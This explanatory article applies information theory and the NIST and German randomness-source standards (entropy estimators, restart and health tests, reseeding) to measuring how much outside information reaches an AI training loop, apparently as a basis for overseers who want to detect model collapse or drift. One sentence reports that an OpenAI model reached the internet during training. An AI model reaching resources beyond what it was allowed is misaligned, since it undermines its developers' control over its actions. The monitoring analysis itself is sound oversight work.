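# Measuring how much new information an AI training loop receives from the outside world

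## Training loops, and what it means to count information in bits

A training loop is a process in which a model's outputs, or judgements of those outputs, become training data for the same model or its successor. Such loops now occur throughout the making of large language models, the AI systems that learn to continue text. Developers begin with pretraining, in which the model reads trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) and adjusts its internal numbers to predict each next token better. They then train it on examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, which follows, the model attempts a task, something scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. At each stage, a model can supply the text, example answers or scores that people used to supply. One round, from producing data to training the next model on it, is called a generation.

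The quantities are large. Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues (2026), in *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report*, describe a family of open models whose data supplier, DatologyAI, generated over 8 trillion tokens of synthetic text while preparing training mixes of 10 and 20 trillion. Roughly 6.5 trillion of these came from rephrasing web documents. (The 8 trillion counts tokens generated, which need not equal tokens trained on.)

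A training loop that runs mostly on its own output can lose accuracy or diversity over the generations, which researchers call model collapse, so an overseer would want to know beforehand how much information still comes from outside. Engineers who build random number generators face a seemingly similar problem. They have to estimate how much unpredictability a physical process delivers, and they run health tests, which are simple continuous checks that raise an alarm when the process seems to have failed. Their methods might help measure how much of the information in a training loop comes from outside it, and an overseer might be able to use that measurement to detect that a model is degenerating or that its values are drifting. So far the link between the two fields is mostly an analogy, and testing it requires a clear boundary around the loop and a clear unit of measurement.

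### Where the boundary runs

Outside information is information about the world that enters the loop without being computed from the loop's own models and stored data. It can come from machines as well as people. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, give the example of an autonomous scientific agent that reads instruments and runs experiments. The agent may need almost no human help, but its observations can still correct its errors. They consider a loop closed to the extent that its training targets, evaluators and evidence all come from one model family, with no independent signal of correctness.

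Newly written human text comes from outside the loop, though a web page collected last week may contain the output of an earlier model in the same loop. Text that the loop's own model generates from stored prompts comes from inside, even if it looks new. Another developer's model can também supply outside information, at least to the extent that it learned things this loop never had. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a corpus of about 8.2 trillion tokens for which the developer generated new synthetic data with both open-source and in-house models. Data labeled "synthetic" can therefore come from inside or outside the loop.

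Rewards can likewise come from outside the loop or from data it already holds. A person's new rating of an answer comes from outside, whereas a score from a reward model trained on last year's ratings is a computation on stored data. Verifiers, which accept or reject outputs by a standard the model does not set, are harder to classify. A laboratory measurement clearly brings in outside information. With a program that checks mathematical proofs, the rules entered the loop once, when engineers installed the program, and on a strict reading every later verdict is a computation on what the loop already holds. Zenil and colleagues still count formal verification as a kind of grounding, because it can show that the model is wrong. Their notion of grounding is broader than outside information, and a loop could score well on one and badly on the other.

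Whether a tool's results bring in information from outside the training loop depends on the tool. A sensor reading or a live web search does, but a calculator's answer does not. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI cuts live internet from all frontier model training*, reports that OpenAI now trains its top models on a cached web, after one of them reached the internet. The information in those cached pages entered the loop when OpenAI saved them, so a model that looks up the same page repeatedly adds nothing new. Old human text that developers replay in each generation also adds no new information, though it may help the model a great deal.

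Token counts can be a misleading measure of outside information, as one recent corpus shows. *It's All Training* (2026), from the company PleIAs and academic partners, presents almost 80 billion tokens of synthetic text generated from about 80 million tokens of seed material, chiefly 58,698 Wikipedia articles. The developers first had a frontier model write sample answers and reasoning, then fine-tuned smaller models on these and used them to produce text at scale. Counting all 80 billion tokens as outside information would overstate the seed material a thousandfold, but counting only the seeds would leave out the knowledge that came from the frontier model and from the ready-made models that the developers fine-tuned. Neither count gives an overseer the right figure, and tokens are probably the wrong unit.

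### Surprisal and the two entropies

Information theory offers a different unit, the bit, which measures surprise. If a model gave probability p(x) to what then occurred, the surprisal of that outcome is

s(x) = −log₂ p(x).

An outcome with probability 1/8 has a surprisal of 3 bits, and a certain outcome has a surprisal of 0. *Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) explains surprisal as the minimum number of bits needed to record the outcome for a reader who has the same model. The surprisal of a whole text is the sum of its tokens' surprisals, each conditional on the tokens before it. This sum is the smallest size to which that model could compress the text, and existing coding methods come within a couple of bits of it on long texts. Surprisal depends on the model as well as the text, so the same sentence can have a surprisal of 10 bits under one model and 60 under another.

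Shannon entropy is the average surprisal of a source P, for someone who knows its probabilities:

H(P) = Σ p(x) log₂ (1/p(x)).

Slides from Sandia National Laboratories use a combination lock as an example. The lock has three independent dials, each with 100 equally likely numbers. Each dial contributes 6.64 bits, so the full combination contains 3 × 6.64, or about 19.9 bits.

Min-entropy is the surprisal of the source's single most likely outcome:

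H∞(P) = −log₂ max p(x).

The two measures agree for the lock because every combination is equally likely, but they differ when some outcomes are more likely than others. The Sandia slides give the example of 128 flips of a coin that lands heads three times in four. The most likely sequence is all heads, with probability (3/4)¹²⁸, which gives a min-entropy of 53.1 bits. The Shannon entropy of the same flips is about 103.8 bits. NIST, the US standards institute, uses min-entropy in its SP 800-90 series on random number generators. Min-entropy is the more cautious measure, which suits cryptography because an attacker will try the most likely value first.

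The gap can be much wider in a source of training data. Suppose that a feed delivers the same document half the time, and otherwise one of 2²⁰ other documents (about a million), all equally likely. The repeated document has probability 1/2 and a surprisal of 1 bit. Each of the others has probability 1/2 × 2⁻²⁰ = 2⁻²¹ and a surprisal of 21 bits. Hence

H = ½ × 1 + ½ × 21 = 11 bits per draw,

H∞ = −log₂ ½ = 1 bit per draw.

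Both figures are correct. The Shannon entropy of 11 bits is the right one for working out how much space a long record of the draws would take up, but it is a poor guide to whether the feed is stuck. If the pool of other documents grew from 2²⁰ to 2⁴⁰, the Shannon entropy would rise to 21 bits, and an overseer who watched only that average would see an improvement. But half of all deliveries would still be the same document, and the min-entropy would still be 1 bit.

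The 21 bits identify one item on a list that the observer already has. They don't measure what the document contains. A model that had never seen the document might need many thousands of bits to write it down.

### Scoring a model against a source

Entropy presupposes someone who knows the true probabilities, and a language model does not. It has its own probabilities, Q, and meets data from a source P. Its average surprisal is the cross-entropy:

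H(P, Q) = Σ p(x) log₂ (1/q(x)).

Suppose a model assigns heads a probability of 3/4, but the coin is fair. The model's loss is 0.415 bits on heads and 2 bits on tails, so the cross-entropy H(P, Q) is about 1.21 bits per flip. Perplexity is 2 to the power H(P, Q), here about 2.31, which corresponds to the uncertainty of a choice among 2.31 equally likely options.

A model that knew the coin was fair would pay only 1 bit per flip. The excess of 0.21 bits is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the model from the source:

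D(P‖Q) = Σ p(x) log₂ (p(x)/q(x)), and H(P, Q) = H(P) + D(P‖Q).

Divergence is zero only when the two sets of probabilities match. It is not symmetric (swapping the coin and the model gives 0.19 bits), and it becomes infinite if the model assigns probability zero to something the source can produce.

The calculation is the same for text. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". We give the model the first three words and look up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". We do the same for each target token, then average the negative logarithms of these probabilities. This average is the cross-entropy loss, or log-perplexity. Developers usually use natural logarithms, which give nats instead of bits; one nat is about 1.44 bits.

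OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should adopt perplexity as a common metric to inform shared safety standards. OpenAI published the log-perplexity of 13 of its models on a fixed set of held-out data from its own code. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. It has dropped from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.76, according to a Chinese-language news report, *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线* (杨, 2026). In bits, that is a fall from 1.43 to 1.10 per token.

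How much of the remaining 1.10 bits a better model could remove depends on how the total divides between H(P), the entropy of the code itself, and D(P‖Q), the model's error. Nobody knows the division. According to 杨, Pachocki concedes that the entropy floor of a body of text is unknown. The same problem arises in training loops, where a high surprise score for a batch of data is not enough to tell whether the data are noisy or the model has more to learn.

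*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a commentary on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, cautions that perplexity covers only pretraining and that it varies with the evaluation data and the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. For example, Sirovatka and colleagues tried a tokenizer that produced about 29% fewer tokens on English text. If two models compressed an English text to the same number of bits, the one with that tokenizer would show about 40% more bits per token. Comparisons between generations of a loop are safe only if the test data and the tokenizer stay fixed, or if one counts bits for the whole text.

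### Information about something else

A page of random digits has high entropy and says nothing about the weather. To ask whether data carry information about the world is to ask about two variables together, and the quantity for that is mutual information:

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y),

where H(X | Y) is the entropy that remains in X, on average, for someone who has seen Y. Let X be a fair coin flip and Y a witness's report of it that is right nine times in ten. Before the report there is 1 bit of uncertainty about the flip, and afterwards about 0.47 bits. The report therefore carries about 0.53 bits about the flip.

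Now let a second person pass on the witness's report, again with nine chances in ten of getting it right. The version at the end of the line matches the coin 82% of the time and carries only about 0.32 bits about it. The data-processing inequality is the general form of this loss. If Z depends on X only through Y, which mathematicians write as the Markov chain X → Y → Z, then

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y).

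Processing data cannot increase the information it carries about something else, whether the processing is random or deterministic, and however clever it is. For a training loop, X would be some fact about the world, Y everything the loop already holds, and Z the text its models write next. The theorem applies only if Z depends on X through Y alone. If a new measurement of X can influence Z without passing through Y, Z may contain information about X that Y did not.

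### Four properties that "new information" runs together

In everyday speech, "new information" implies four properties, but data in a training loop can have some of them without the others. Data are *unpredictable* when they remain surprising even to an observer who knows how the source behaves. They are *new to this model* when the model's own surprisal is high, which may only mean that the model predicts poorly. A multiplication table, for example, is perfectly predictable but still new to an untrained model. Data are *learnable* when they contain structure that a learner with limited computing power can extract and reuse. They are *external in origin* when they came from outside the loop.

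*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) discusses several of the cases where one of the properties is present without another. Configuration files full of randomly generated access keys have almost no learnable content. A strong pseudorandom generator is a short program that expands a small secret seed into a long output, which no observer with realistic computing power can distinguish from true randomness without the seed. The game-playing system AlphaZero reached superhuman strength with no human data, by playing against itself under fixed rules.

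| Data | Unpredictable | New to this model | Learnable | External in origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First report of an event the model has never met | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Fresh download of a page the model knows by heart | no | no | no | yes |
| Random access keys in a newly collected file | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Pseudorandom output from a seed stored in the loop | yes, without the seed | yes | no | no |
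| AlphaZero's early games against itself | in part | yes | yes | no |

The last row seems to conflict with the data-processing inequality, which, as Finzi and colleagues observe, seems to imply that synthetic data add nothing. They attribute the conflict to the assumption in classical information theory that observers have unlimited computing power. The last column raises a separate difficulty. Whether data came from outside depends on their history, and none of the formulas above takes that history as an input.

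## How engineers estimate and monitor a source of randomness

Engineers who build random number generators cannot tell where a bit came from by looking at it, so they study the device that produced it as well as its output. NIST standard SP 800-90B, *Recommendation for the Entropy Sources Used for Random Bit Generation* (Sönmez Turan, Barker and colleagues, 2018), sets out the American procedure for estimating a source's min-entropy before anyone relies on the source, and for detecting later failures.

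### From a physical process to random bits

Every generator needs a noise source, the physical process that makes its output unpredictable. One example is a ring oscillator, a loop of logic gates whose output keeps flipping between 0 and 1 with tiny random variations in timing. If a second circuit reads the output at intervals, those variations make the value it reads uncertain. Engineers call this step digitization, and its results are the raw data. Some sources, which Sönmez Turan and colleagues call non-physical, have no dedicated hardware and rely on system timings or a user's mouse movements.

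Raw data may be biased, and neighbouring samples may be related, so a maker can add a conditioning step that passes the data through a fixed function such as a cryptographic hash. The function is deterministic, so it cannot add entropy, but it can concentrate the same entropy into fewer bits. Suppose each raw bit carries 0.5 bits of min-entropy. A block of 512 raw bits then carries 256 bits of min-entropy, and if a hash condenses the block to 256 bits, the standard's formula gives the output an entropy of 255 bits. If a function compresses its input to 64 bits and then expands it to 128, the output counts for at most 64 bits of entropy.

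Health tests have to examine the raw data before conditioning, because the output of a good hash function looks random even when the noise source has stopped working. No later component can replace the lost entropy.

### How a source gets its entropy figure

The maker of a noise source gives the first estimate of how much entropy to expect from it and must support that figure with a technical argument. The maker must also explain how the source works, where its unpredictability comes from and why its entropy rate should stay steady in normal use.

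An accredited laboratory then runs statistical estimators on at least a million raw samples. If each sample has several bits, the laboratory runs the estimators twice, once on the whole samples and once on the same data written out as a string of single bits. With n bits per sample, the initial figure is

H_I = min(H_maker, H_samples, n × H_bits).

A source is credited with the lower of two entropy figures, the one its maker argues for and the one the estimators give. If the maker argues for 0.7 bits per sample, an estimate of 0.9 leaves the figure at 0.7, and an estimate of 0.6 lowers it to 0.6.

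A maker may mix in extra noise sources, but only the primary one is credited with entropy. Sönmez Turan and colleagues explain that the joint entropy of several sources is hard to estimate when the sources depend on each other, as the arrival times of network packets and the access times of a hard drive might. Eight copies of the same ring oscillator count as a single source.

### Testing whether samples are independent

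The laboratory chooses estimators based on whether the samples are independent and identically distributed (IID), meaning that every sample has the same probabilities and no sample gives any information about another.

If samples are IID, shuffling them should make no systematic difference. The laboratory computes 11 statistics on the original sequence, then shuffles it 10,000 times and recomputes the statistics after each shuffle. One statistic is the running total's largest deviation from what it would be if every sample equalled the mean, which can reveal a slow drift. Another is the size of the data after compression with bzip2, which can reveal repeated patterns. The laboratory rejects the IID assumption if the original sequence ranks roughly among the top or bottom five in 10,000 on any statistic. Further tests check whether neighbouring samples are related, whether ten successive stretches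 of the data have the same distribution, and whether any repeated string is too long to be a coincidence.

Samples that pass these tests show no evidence of dependence, but the maker must also argue from the source's design that they are IID. Without that argument, the laboratory has to treat them as dependent.

### The ten estimators

For IID samples, the laboratory needs only the most-common-value estimate. It finds the share p̂ of the most frequent value among L samples and adds a margin for sampling error:

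p_u = min(1, p̂ + 2.576 √(p̂(1 − p̂)/(L − 1))).

The factor 2.576 makes p_u the upper end of a 99% confidence interval, and the estimate is −log₂ p_u. The standard gives an example with 20 samples, 8 of which have the same value, so p̂ = 0.4. The upper bound is

p_u = 0.4 + 2.576 × √(0.24/19) = 0.6895,

which gives an estimate of about 0.54 bits per sample. Without the margin it would be 1.32 bits. With a million samples and the same p̂, the margin would almost vanish and the estimate would be 1.317 bits, so the penalty is mostly for having so little data.

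For this example, NIST's 2018 text gives the upper bound as 0.6895 and then, in the next step, as 0.6822. In its list of errata, NIST (2025) proposes 0.6822 and an estimate of 0.5518 bits, but those figures come from dividing by 20, whereas the formula divides by L − 1, which is 19. NIST notes that the errata are not official changes, so the formula still applies and the estimate remains 0.54 bits.

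The most-common-value estimate can be far too high when samples depend on each other. If a source fails and starts strictly alternating between 0 and 1, each value makes up half of the data, so the estimate from a million samples is 0.996 bits per sample. Yet anyone who has noticed the pattern can predict every bit. The Markov estimate, which accounts for how each bit depends on the previous one, is 1/128, or about 0.008, bits per sample for the same data.

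When samples may depend on one another, a laboratory runs up to ten entropy estimators and takes the lowest result. Three of the estimators work only on single bits.

| Estimator | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Most common value | Share of the most frequent value |
| Collision (single bits only) | Average wait until a value repeats |
| Markov (single bits only) | Probability of the likeliest 128-bit sequence, if each bit depends on the one before |
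| Compression (single bits only) | How far apart repeats of the same six-bit block lie |
| t-tuple | Frequency of the commonest pairs, triples and longer strings |
| Longest repeated substring | How often strings recur that are too long for the t-tuple estimate |
| Most common in window | Success in guessing the commonest value among the last 63, 255, 1,023 or 4,095 samples |
| Lag | Success in guessing that the value from a fixed number of steps back, up to 128, will recur |
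| Markov model with counting | Success in guessing whatever has most often followed the last 1 to 16 samples |
| LZ78Y | Success in guessing from a growing dictionary of earlier strings |

The last four are predictors, which go through the data in order and guess each sample from those before it. The first three of these each run several simple rules in parallel, track how well each rule does, and guess with whichever has done best so far. For example, the lag predictor would soon detect that an alternating source repeats every two samples.

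Each predictor's entropy estimate uses the higher of two success rates. The first is the share of all guesses that were correct, with a margin for error. The second is based on the longest run of correct guesses, because a source may become temporarily predictable. Suppose a predictor guesses half of 1,000,000 bits correctly. The first rate alone would suggest almost 1 bit of entropy per sample. But if the longest run of correct guesses was 99, the standard's table converts that run to a success rate of 0.84, which lowers the estimate to 0.25 bits.

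Like a language model's loss, a predictor's score depends on the predictor as well as the source. Even if all four predictors fail, a better one might succeed. Sönmez Turan and colleagues accept that dependent data can lead to overestimates. They use a large and varied set of estimators to make a gross overestimate less likely, and warn that the estimators should not replace an in-depth analysis of the source.

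The estimators also work well only for sources with more than 0.1 bits of entropy per sample, and the laboratory must reduce any source with more than 256 distinct values to 256 or fewer (a language model's vocabulary is far larger). This reduction can greatly lower the entropy credited to the source. If a maker keeps only the 4 most variable bits of a 32-bit clock reading, the credit is at most 4 bits per reading.

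### Restarting the source a thousand times

The restart test is meant to detect whether a source produces similar output each time it is switched on, which a single long recording cannot show. If a device always started in the same state and followed the same course, each recording might look random, but an attacker who had seen one would know the next.

The laboratory restarts the source 1,000 times and records the first 1,000 usable samples after each restart. It arranges them in a grid, where each row holds the samples from one restart and each column holds the samples at one position, such as the fifth, across all restarts. If a device produces the same sequence after every restart, its rows might look random, but each column would contain one value repeated 1,000 times.

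The test begins with a sanity check. The laboratory counts how often the most frequent value appears in each of the 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, and takes the highest count. It then calculates the chance of a count at least that high for a value with probability 2^(−H_I), the largest probability consistent with the initial entropy figure. If the result is below 0.000005, the source fails and gets no entropy credit. A source credited with 1 bit per sample fails if the count reaches about 570 in 1,000. The threshold is so low because the laboratory is in effect running 2,000 checks, and a sound source is meant to fail only about 1% of the time.

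If the source passes, the laboratory runs the estimators again on the whole grid, once row by row and once column by column. The source fails if either result is less than half the initial estimate. Otherwise, the laboratory uses the lowest of the three estimates as the source's entropy. For example, if the initial estimate is 0.6 bits and the column-by-column result is 0.5, the final estimate is 0.5, provided the row-by-row result is no lower. If the column-by-column result is 0.29, the source fails.

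*NIST Special Publication 800-90B Comments*, a set of comments submitted to NIST, objects that the sanity check fails sound sources far more often than intended. In theory, the failure rate is nearly 100% for "wide" data, in which each sample can take many values. According to the comments, the probability calculation is right for a value chosen in advance, the one the source is most likely to produce. But the laboratory counts whichever value was most frequent in each row or column, and when there are many possible values, one of them is likely to appear unusually often somewhere by chance.

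A calculation for two ideal sources supports the objection. A fair coin has only two values, so it fails the check at most about 2% of the time instead of 1%. A source with 256 equally likely values, credited with its full 8 bits, fails if any value appears at least 16 times in any row or column. That gives 512,000 chances to fail (256 values in each of 2,000 rows and columns), and the source would fail about four times in five. If the estimators credited it with only 7.9 bits, it would still fail about a third of the time.

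In a later version of the comments, *UL SP800-90B final comments*, Hill (2019) also reports an error in the test that compares the distributions of ten successive stretches of the data. The error appears when the number of samples is not a multiple of ten. NIST's errata list of May 2025 has only two entries, both about single numerical values, and addresses neither complaint. A false alarm is serious here because the maker loses all credit for a healthy source.

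### Health tests on a running source

Temperature, humidity and electric fields can disturb a noise source after it leaves the laboratory. The standard therefore requires health tests at start-up, on at least 1,024 samples, and continuously while the source runs. It must also be possible to run them on demand. Health tests check whether a source still behaves as expected from its entropy figure H. General tests for perfect randomness are unsuitable because most working noise sources are somewhat biased and would nearly always fail them.

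The repetition count test raises an alarm if the same value occurs C times in a row. A source with min-entropy H produces n identical samples in a row with probability at most 2^(−H(n−1)). If α is the false-alarm probability that the maker is willing to accept, the cutoff is

C = 1 + ⌈−log₂ α / H⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. With α = 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million, the cutoff is 41 for a source credited with 0.5 bits per sample, 21 for one with 1 bit and 4 for one with 8 bits.

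This test detects a source stuck on one value, but little else. Sönmez Turan and colleagues give the example of a source with 8 bits per sample and a stricter α of 2⁻⁴⁰, which puts the cutoff at 6. If the source lost half its entropy, so that each sample had a 1 in 16 chance of matching the previous one, the test would take about a million samples to detect the loss.

The adaptive proportion test is more sensitive. It takes one sample and counts how often the same value appears in a window of W samples, including the first. The window is 1,024 samples long for a source with only two possible values and 512 for any other. The cutoff is the smallest C for which

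Pr(B ≥ C) ≤ α,

where B has a binomial distribution with W trials and success probability 2^(−H). For a source with H = 1 and a window of 512, even the most likely value should appear only about 256 times. The cutoff is 311 at α = 2⁻²⁰ and 325 at α = 2⁻³⁰.

The test still tends to miss small losses of entropy. Suppose the most likely value's share rises from 50% to 55%. With a cutoff of 311, the test would raise an alarm in only about one window in 300. If the share rose to 70%, it would raise an alarm in almost every window that began with that value.

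Choosing α is a compromise between missed failures and false alarms. The standard recommends a value between 2⁻²⁰ and 2⁻⁴⁰ but accepts lower ones. For a source that produces a million samples a second, an α of 2⁻²⁰ could mean a false alarm about every second, and an α of 2⁻⁴⁰ one about every 13 days. A maker can also reduce false alarms by claiming less entropy, because a lower H raises both cutoffs. The generator does not have to hold back its output while a test collects samples, so it may release poor data before the alarm sounds.

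Both tests check whether a single value has become too common. Hill points out in *The SP800-90B Approved Health Tests and Their Cutoffs* that the adaptive proportion test is unlikely to detect any other kind of failure. The alternating source, for example, passes both tests because it never produces the same value twice in a row, and each value appears 512 times in a window of 1,024, well below the cutoff of 589. A source that repeatedly counted from 0 to 255 would also pass. The standard therefore requires makers to document every failure they know of or suspect, including such periodic output, and to add tests that detect it.

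Makers may also replace the two standard tests with their own if these detect the same failures. The requirements for replacement tests are also aimed at large failures. If the most likely value's probability rises from 2^(−H) to 2^(−H/2), which halves the min-entropy, the tests must detect the change within 50,000 samples at least half the time.

### Germany's demand for a model of the source

Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) relies more heavily on understanding the device. *Bridging the Gap Between Standards on Random Number Generation* (Barker, Kelsey and colleagues, 2026), by authors from the BSI and NIST, compares the BSI's rules, AIS 20/31, with the NIST series.

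AIS 20/31 requires a stochastic model for a physical noise source, while NIST allows one but doesn't require it. Ideally, the model specifies a set of probability distributions that contains the true distribution of the raw data. For a ring oscillator, the model might describe how timing variations build up between readings, and the maker could then derive a lower bound on the entropy of each bit. The maker must justify the model using the device's design and the research literature, and can support it with statistical tests.

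The German rules also set a fixed minimum for the entropy per output bit, whereas NIST does not. A generator in the German class PTG.2, roughly equivalent to NIST's physical entropy source, must deliver at least 0.98 bits of min-entropy or 0.9998 bits of Shannon entropy per output bit. An evaluator also runs a fixed set of statistical tests on the output. Barker and colleagues say that these "black box" tests, which use no knowledge of how the device works, can disprove an entropy claim but cannot verify it. They think a trustworthy estimate requires knowledge of the underlying process.

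NIST supplies two standard health tests, whereas the BSI requires applicants to choose their own and show that they work. One test must detect a total failure of the source, based on an analysis of how the source can fail. Another must detect an unacceptable loss of quality, and the applicant has to fit it to the stochastic model. This takes more work than applying a standard cutoff, but the tests should be better at catching the failures a particular device is prone to.

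Even Germany does not require a stochastic model for non-physical sources. Instead, the generator must collect at least 240 bits of min-entropy from each of two sources that work on different principles before it produces any output. Barker and colleagues consider the evaluation of non-physical sources generally less reliable, partly because neither the developer nor the evaluator usually controls the environment where the sources run. By analogy, text collected from the web would be closer to a non-physical source than to a ring oscillator.

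### Reseeding and fresh entropy

Applications seldom take random numbers directly from a noise source. They usually use a pseudorandom generator, which NIST calls a deterministic generator. *Recommendation for Random Bit Generator (RBG) Constructions* (Barker, Kelsey and colleagues, 2025), published in September as the standard SP 800-90C, specifies how to combine such generators with noise sources.

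A deterministic generator adds no entropy to its seed, however much output it produces. An attacker who learns its internal state can calculate all its later output, unless the generator is reseeded with fresh entropy, meaning new unpredictability from a noise source. NIST calls this protection prediction resistance. An earlier standard let applications request reseeding and output together, but SP 800-90C requires a request to reseed followed by a separate request for output. Applications can also feed the generator additional data, but this does not count towards prediction resistance.

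Enough fresh entropy has to arrive at once. Suppose an attacker knows the generator's state, the noise source adds 10 random bits at a time, and the attacker sees some output after each addition. The attacker can work out the new state each time by checking all 1,024 possibilities against the output. After 24 additions the generator has received 240 bits, but the attacker has needed at most 24,576 guesses. If all 240 bits had arrived together, the attacker would have faced 2²⁴⁰ possibilities. The total is 240 bits in both cases, so an engineer who tracked only the total could not tell them apart.

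Types of generator differ in how often they receive fresh entropy. In NIST's RBG1 design, the generator receives a seed from outside once and can never reseed. An RBG2 generator contains its own entropy source and can reseed on request. An RBG3 generator takes in fresh entropy continually, so its output has practically as much entropy as it has bits. Germany's class DRG.4, which resembles RBG2, requires at least 240 bits of fresh min-entropy for every 2¹⁷ (131,072) bits of output, or about one bit of min-entropy for every 546 bits of output.

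Both agencies also allow one deterministic generator to seed another, since software often has no direct access to a noise source. The generators then form a tree, whose root gets its seed from an initial source of randomness. Barker and colleagues say that a crucial goal of the German rules is to prevent seed loops, in which generators seed one another, much as a model might train on its own output. The rules therefore allow a generator other than the root to take a new seed only from the generator that first seeded it or from a sibling of that generator. The BSI evaluates the tree as a whole, because examining only one generator and the one that seeds it could not establish that either was secure.

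## Why the data alone cannot show that it came from outside

Germany's refusal to judge a generator without the rest of its seed tree follows from a general limit on what samples can prove. The argument for that limit has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A generator can stretch a short secret seed into a long stream that no feasible test can distinguish from true randomness.
2. The stream has no more entropy than the seed.
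3. A test that sees only samples therefore gives almost the same verdict on the stretched seed as on a truly random source.
4. So no such test can certify that a source is still supplying fresh entropy.

### Stretching a seed

Finzi and colleagues give the standard definition of a pseudorandom generator, a function G that turns k random bits into a longer string of n bits. For every feasible test D,

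|Pr(D(G(s)) = 1) − Pr(D(u) = 1)| ≤ ε,

where s is a random seed, u is a truly random string of n bits, and an output of 1 means that the test accepts the string. "Feasible" means that the test's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of k. The gap ε has to shrink faster than one over any such power. One practical recipe, used by the machine-learning library JAX, is to encrypt the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on with the seed as the key.

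Nobody has proved that such generators exist, so the first premise is a conjecture. It is a safe one, since much of modern cryptography depends on it.

The second premise follows from counting. A 256-bit seed has 2²⁵⁶ possible values, so the generator can produce at most 2²⁵⁶ different streams, and the entropy of its output is at most 256 bits. Over a gigabyte of output, or 8 billion bits, that is at most about 0.00000003 bits of entropy per bit. Yet NIST's estimators would give the stream nearly the same score as a perfect source.

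If a test accepts a perfect source 99% of the time, then by the definition it also accepts the stretched seed about 99% of the time. A stricter test would reject more of both. Replacing the test with a language model would not help, because any practical model's surprisal would be about 1 bit per bit in either case. Finzi and colleagues prove a related theorem about time-bounded entropy.

The argument does not apply to anyone who knows the seed, because they can regenerate the stream and compare. An observer with enough computing power can do the same by trying every seed, which is realistic when the seed is short. Saarinen's *NIST SP 800-22 and GM/T 0005-2012 Tests* discusses a generator with a 31-bit state, which has only about two billion possible values.

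Tests can still disprove an entropy claim, for example when a source is stuck or heavily biased.

### Why the standard asks for raw noise and an explanation

NIST published SP 800-22, a suite of 15 statistical tests that many makers of random number generators used as proof of quality. Bassham, Rukhin and colleagues (2010) warned in its documentation, *A Statistical Test Suite for Random and Pseudorandom Number Generators*, that no set of statistical tests can absolutely certify a generator. Saarinen points out that the suite's reference generators pass the tests although none of them is secure. In one of them, the last bit of each 512-bit block alternates between 0 and 1. Standard cryptographic algorithms pass even without a secret seed, when anyone can reproduce their output. NIST (2022) decided to revise the document and to reject its use for assessing cryptographic generators.

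SP 800-90B avoids this problem by requiring the maker to give a physical explanation of the noise, and by testing the noise before conditioning, because conditioning generally introduces pseudorandomness. The standard also controls how the samples reach the laboratory, since the samples alone cannot show which device produced them. According to Sönmez Turan and colleagues, the laboratory can collect the samples itself or watch the maker do so. Otherwise, the maker has to supply a specification of the collection procedure and a signed statement that the procedure was followed.

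Nieto Morales, Bishwas and Varghese (2025), in *Quantum-enabled framework for the Advanced Encryption Standard in the post-quantum era*, encountered this problem with a commercial USB quantum random number generator. The device releases only output that an internal deterministic generator has processed. A gigabyte of this output scored 7.99 bits of min-entropy per byte on the most-common-value estimate, and NIST's full set of estimators gave 7.46 for a smaller portion. We can infer little about the quantum process behind the output from either figure.

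The researchers then simulated eight faults in software and ran versions of the two standard health tests on each. The tests caught seven, including a source stuck on one value, a 60% bias and a periodic pattern. They missed the eighth, a linear congruential generator, which computes each number from the last by a simple formula. Its output is predictable but evenly spread. Nieto Morales and colleagues concluded that such diagnostics "cannot replace source assurance".

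That experiment is weaker than the theoretical argument in one way, since a test designed for linear congruential generators would have caught this one. Their restart test may be more telling. They restarted the program on the host computer but left the device running, and NIST's software accepted the resulting grid and returned 7.35 bits per byte. The researchers say this was not a valid restart test, but the software had no way to detect that.

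Even access to raw noise can leave doubt about how much of it is random. *Zirah* (Bin Junaid, 2026) describes a home-built signing device whose randomness comes from a transistor. NIST's estimators put the entropy of its raw samples at 6.9 bits per byte. About 5% of the signal's variance came from regular oscillations near 116 Hz that Bin Junaid could not explain, and the device is designed to count only 1 bit of entropy per byte.

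### From random bits to text

A language model also turns random numbers into a long output. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and a sampling program uses a random number to pick one. If all the random numbers come from a 64-bit seed, the model, the prompt and the seed completely determine the text, so a million tokens of it contain at most 64 bits that the loop did not already have. If the model's surprisal averages one bit per token, the total for the same text is still a million bits.

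Replacing the seed with a hardware noise source would make the entropy real, but the new bits would be about electrical noise in a chip and would add no information about history or medicine.

One part of the argument is stronger for text, because a model can produce exactly the same string as an outside source. Suppose a reporter visits a bridge and writes that it reopened on Tuesday, and a model writes the same sentence as a guess. No test of the sentence could show which of them wrote it, even with unlimited computing power. Similarly, if a developer feeds in an old web page for a second time, only a comparison with the loop's records would reveal the repeat.

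The indistinguishability claim is weaker for model-written text, because such text is often detectable. Models have habits of wording that differ from people's, and small differences add up over many documents. A detector that flags 12% of model-written documents and 10% of human ones is almost useless on a single document. In a batch of 10,000, however, it would flag about 1,200 if a model had written them all and about 1,000 if people had, with a standard deviation of about 30, so the batch would be easy to classify. By contrast, no feasible number of samples is enough to distinguish a pseudorandom generator's output from true randomness.

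Even a perfect detector of model-written text would not tell an overseer which information is new to the training loop. Human text replayed from earlier training is not new to the loop, and text from another developer's model may contain information that is.

### Hard cases

It is harder to say whether a document came from outside the loop when it has a mixed history. If a person asks the loop's model a question, rewrites the answer and posts it, a detector may well classify the post as human. If the person added nothing, the facts in the post still came from the model, and the data-processing inequality applies. But people usually add some information. Choosing the best of eight answers supplies up to 3 bits, and correcting a false date from personal knowledge supplies information the model lacked. The post then comes partly from outside, but its wording doesn't reliably show how much.

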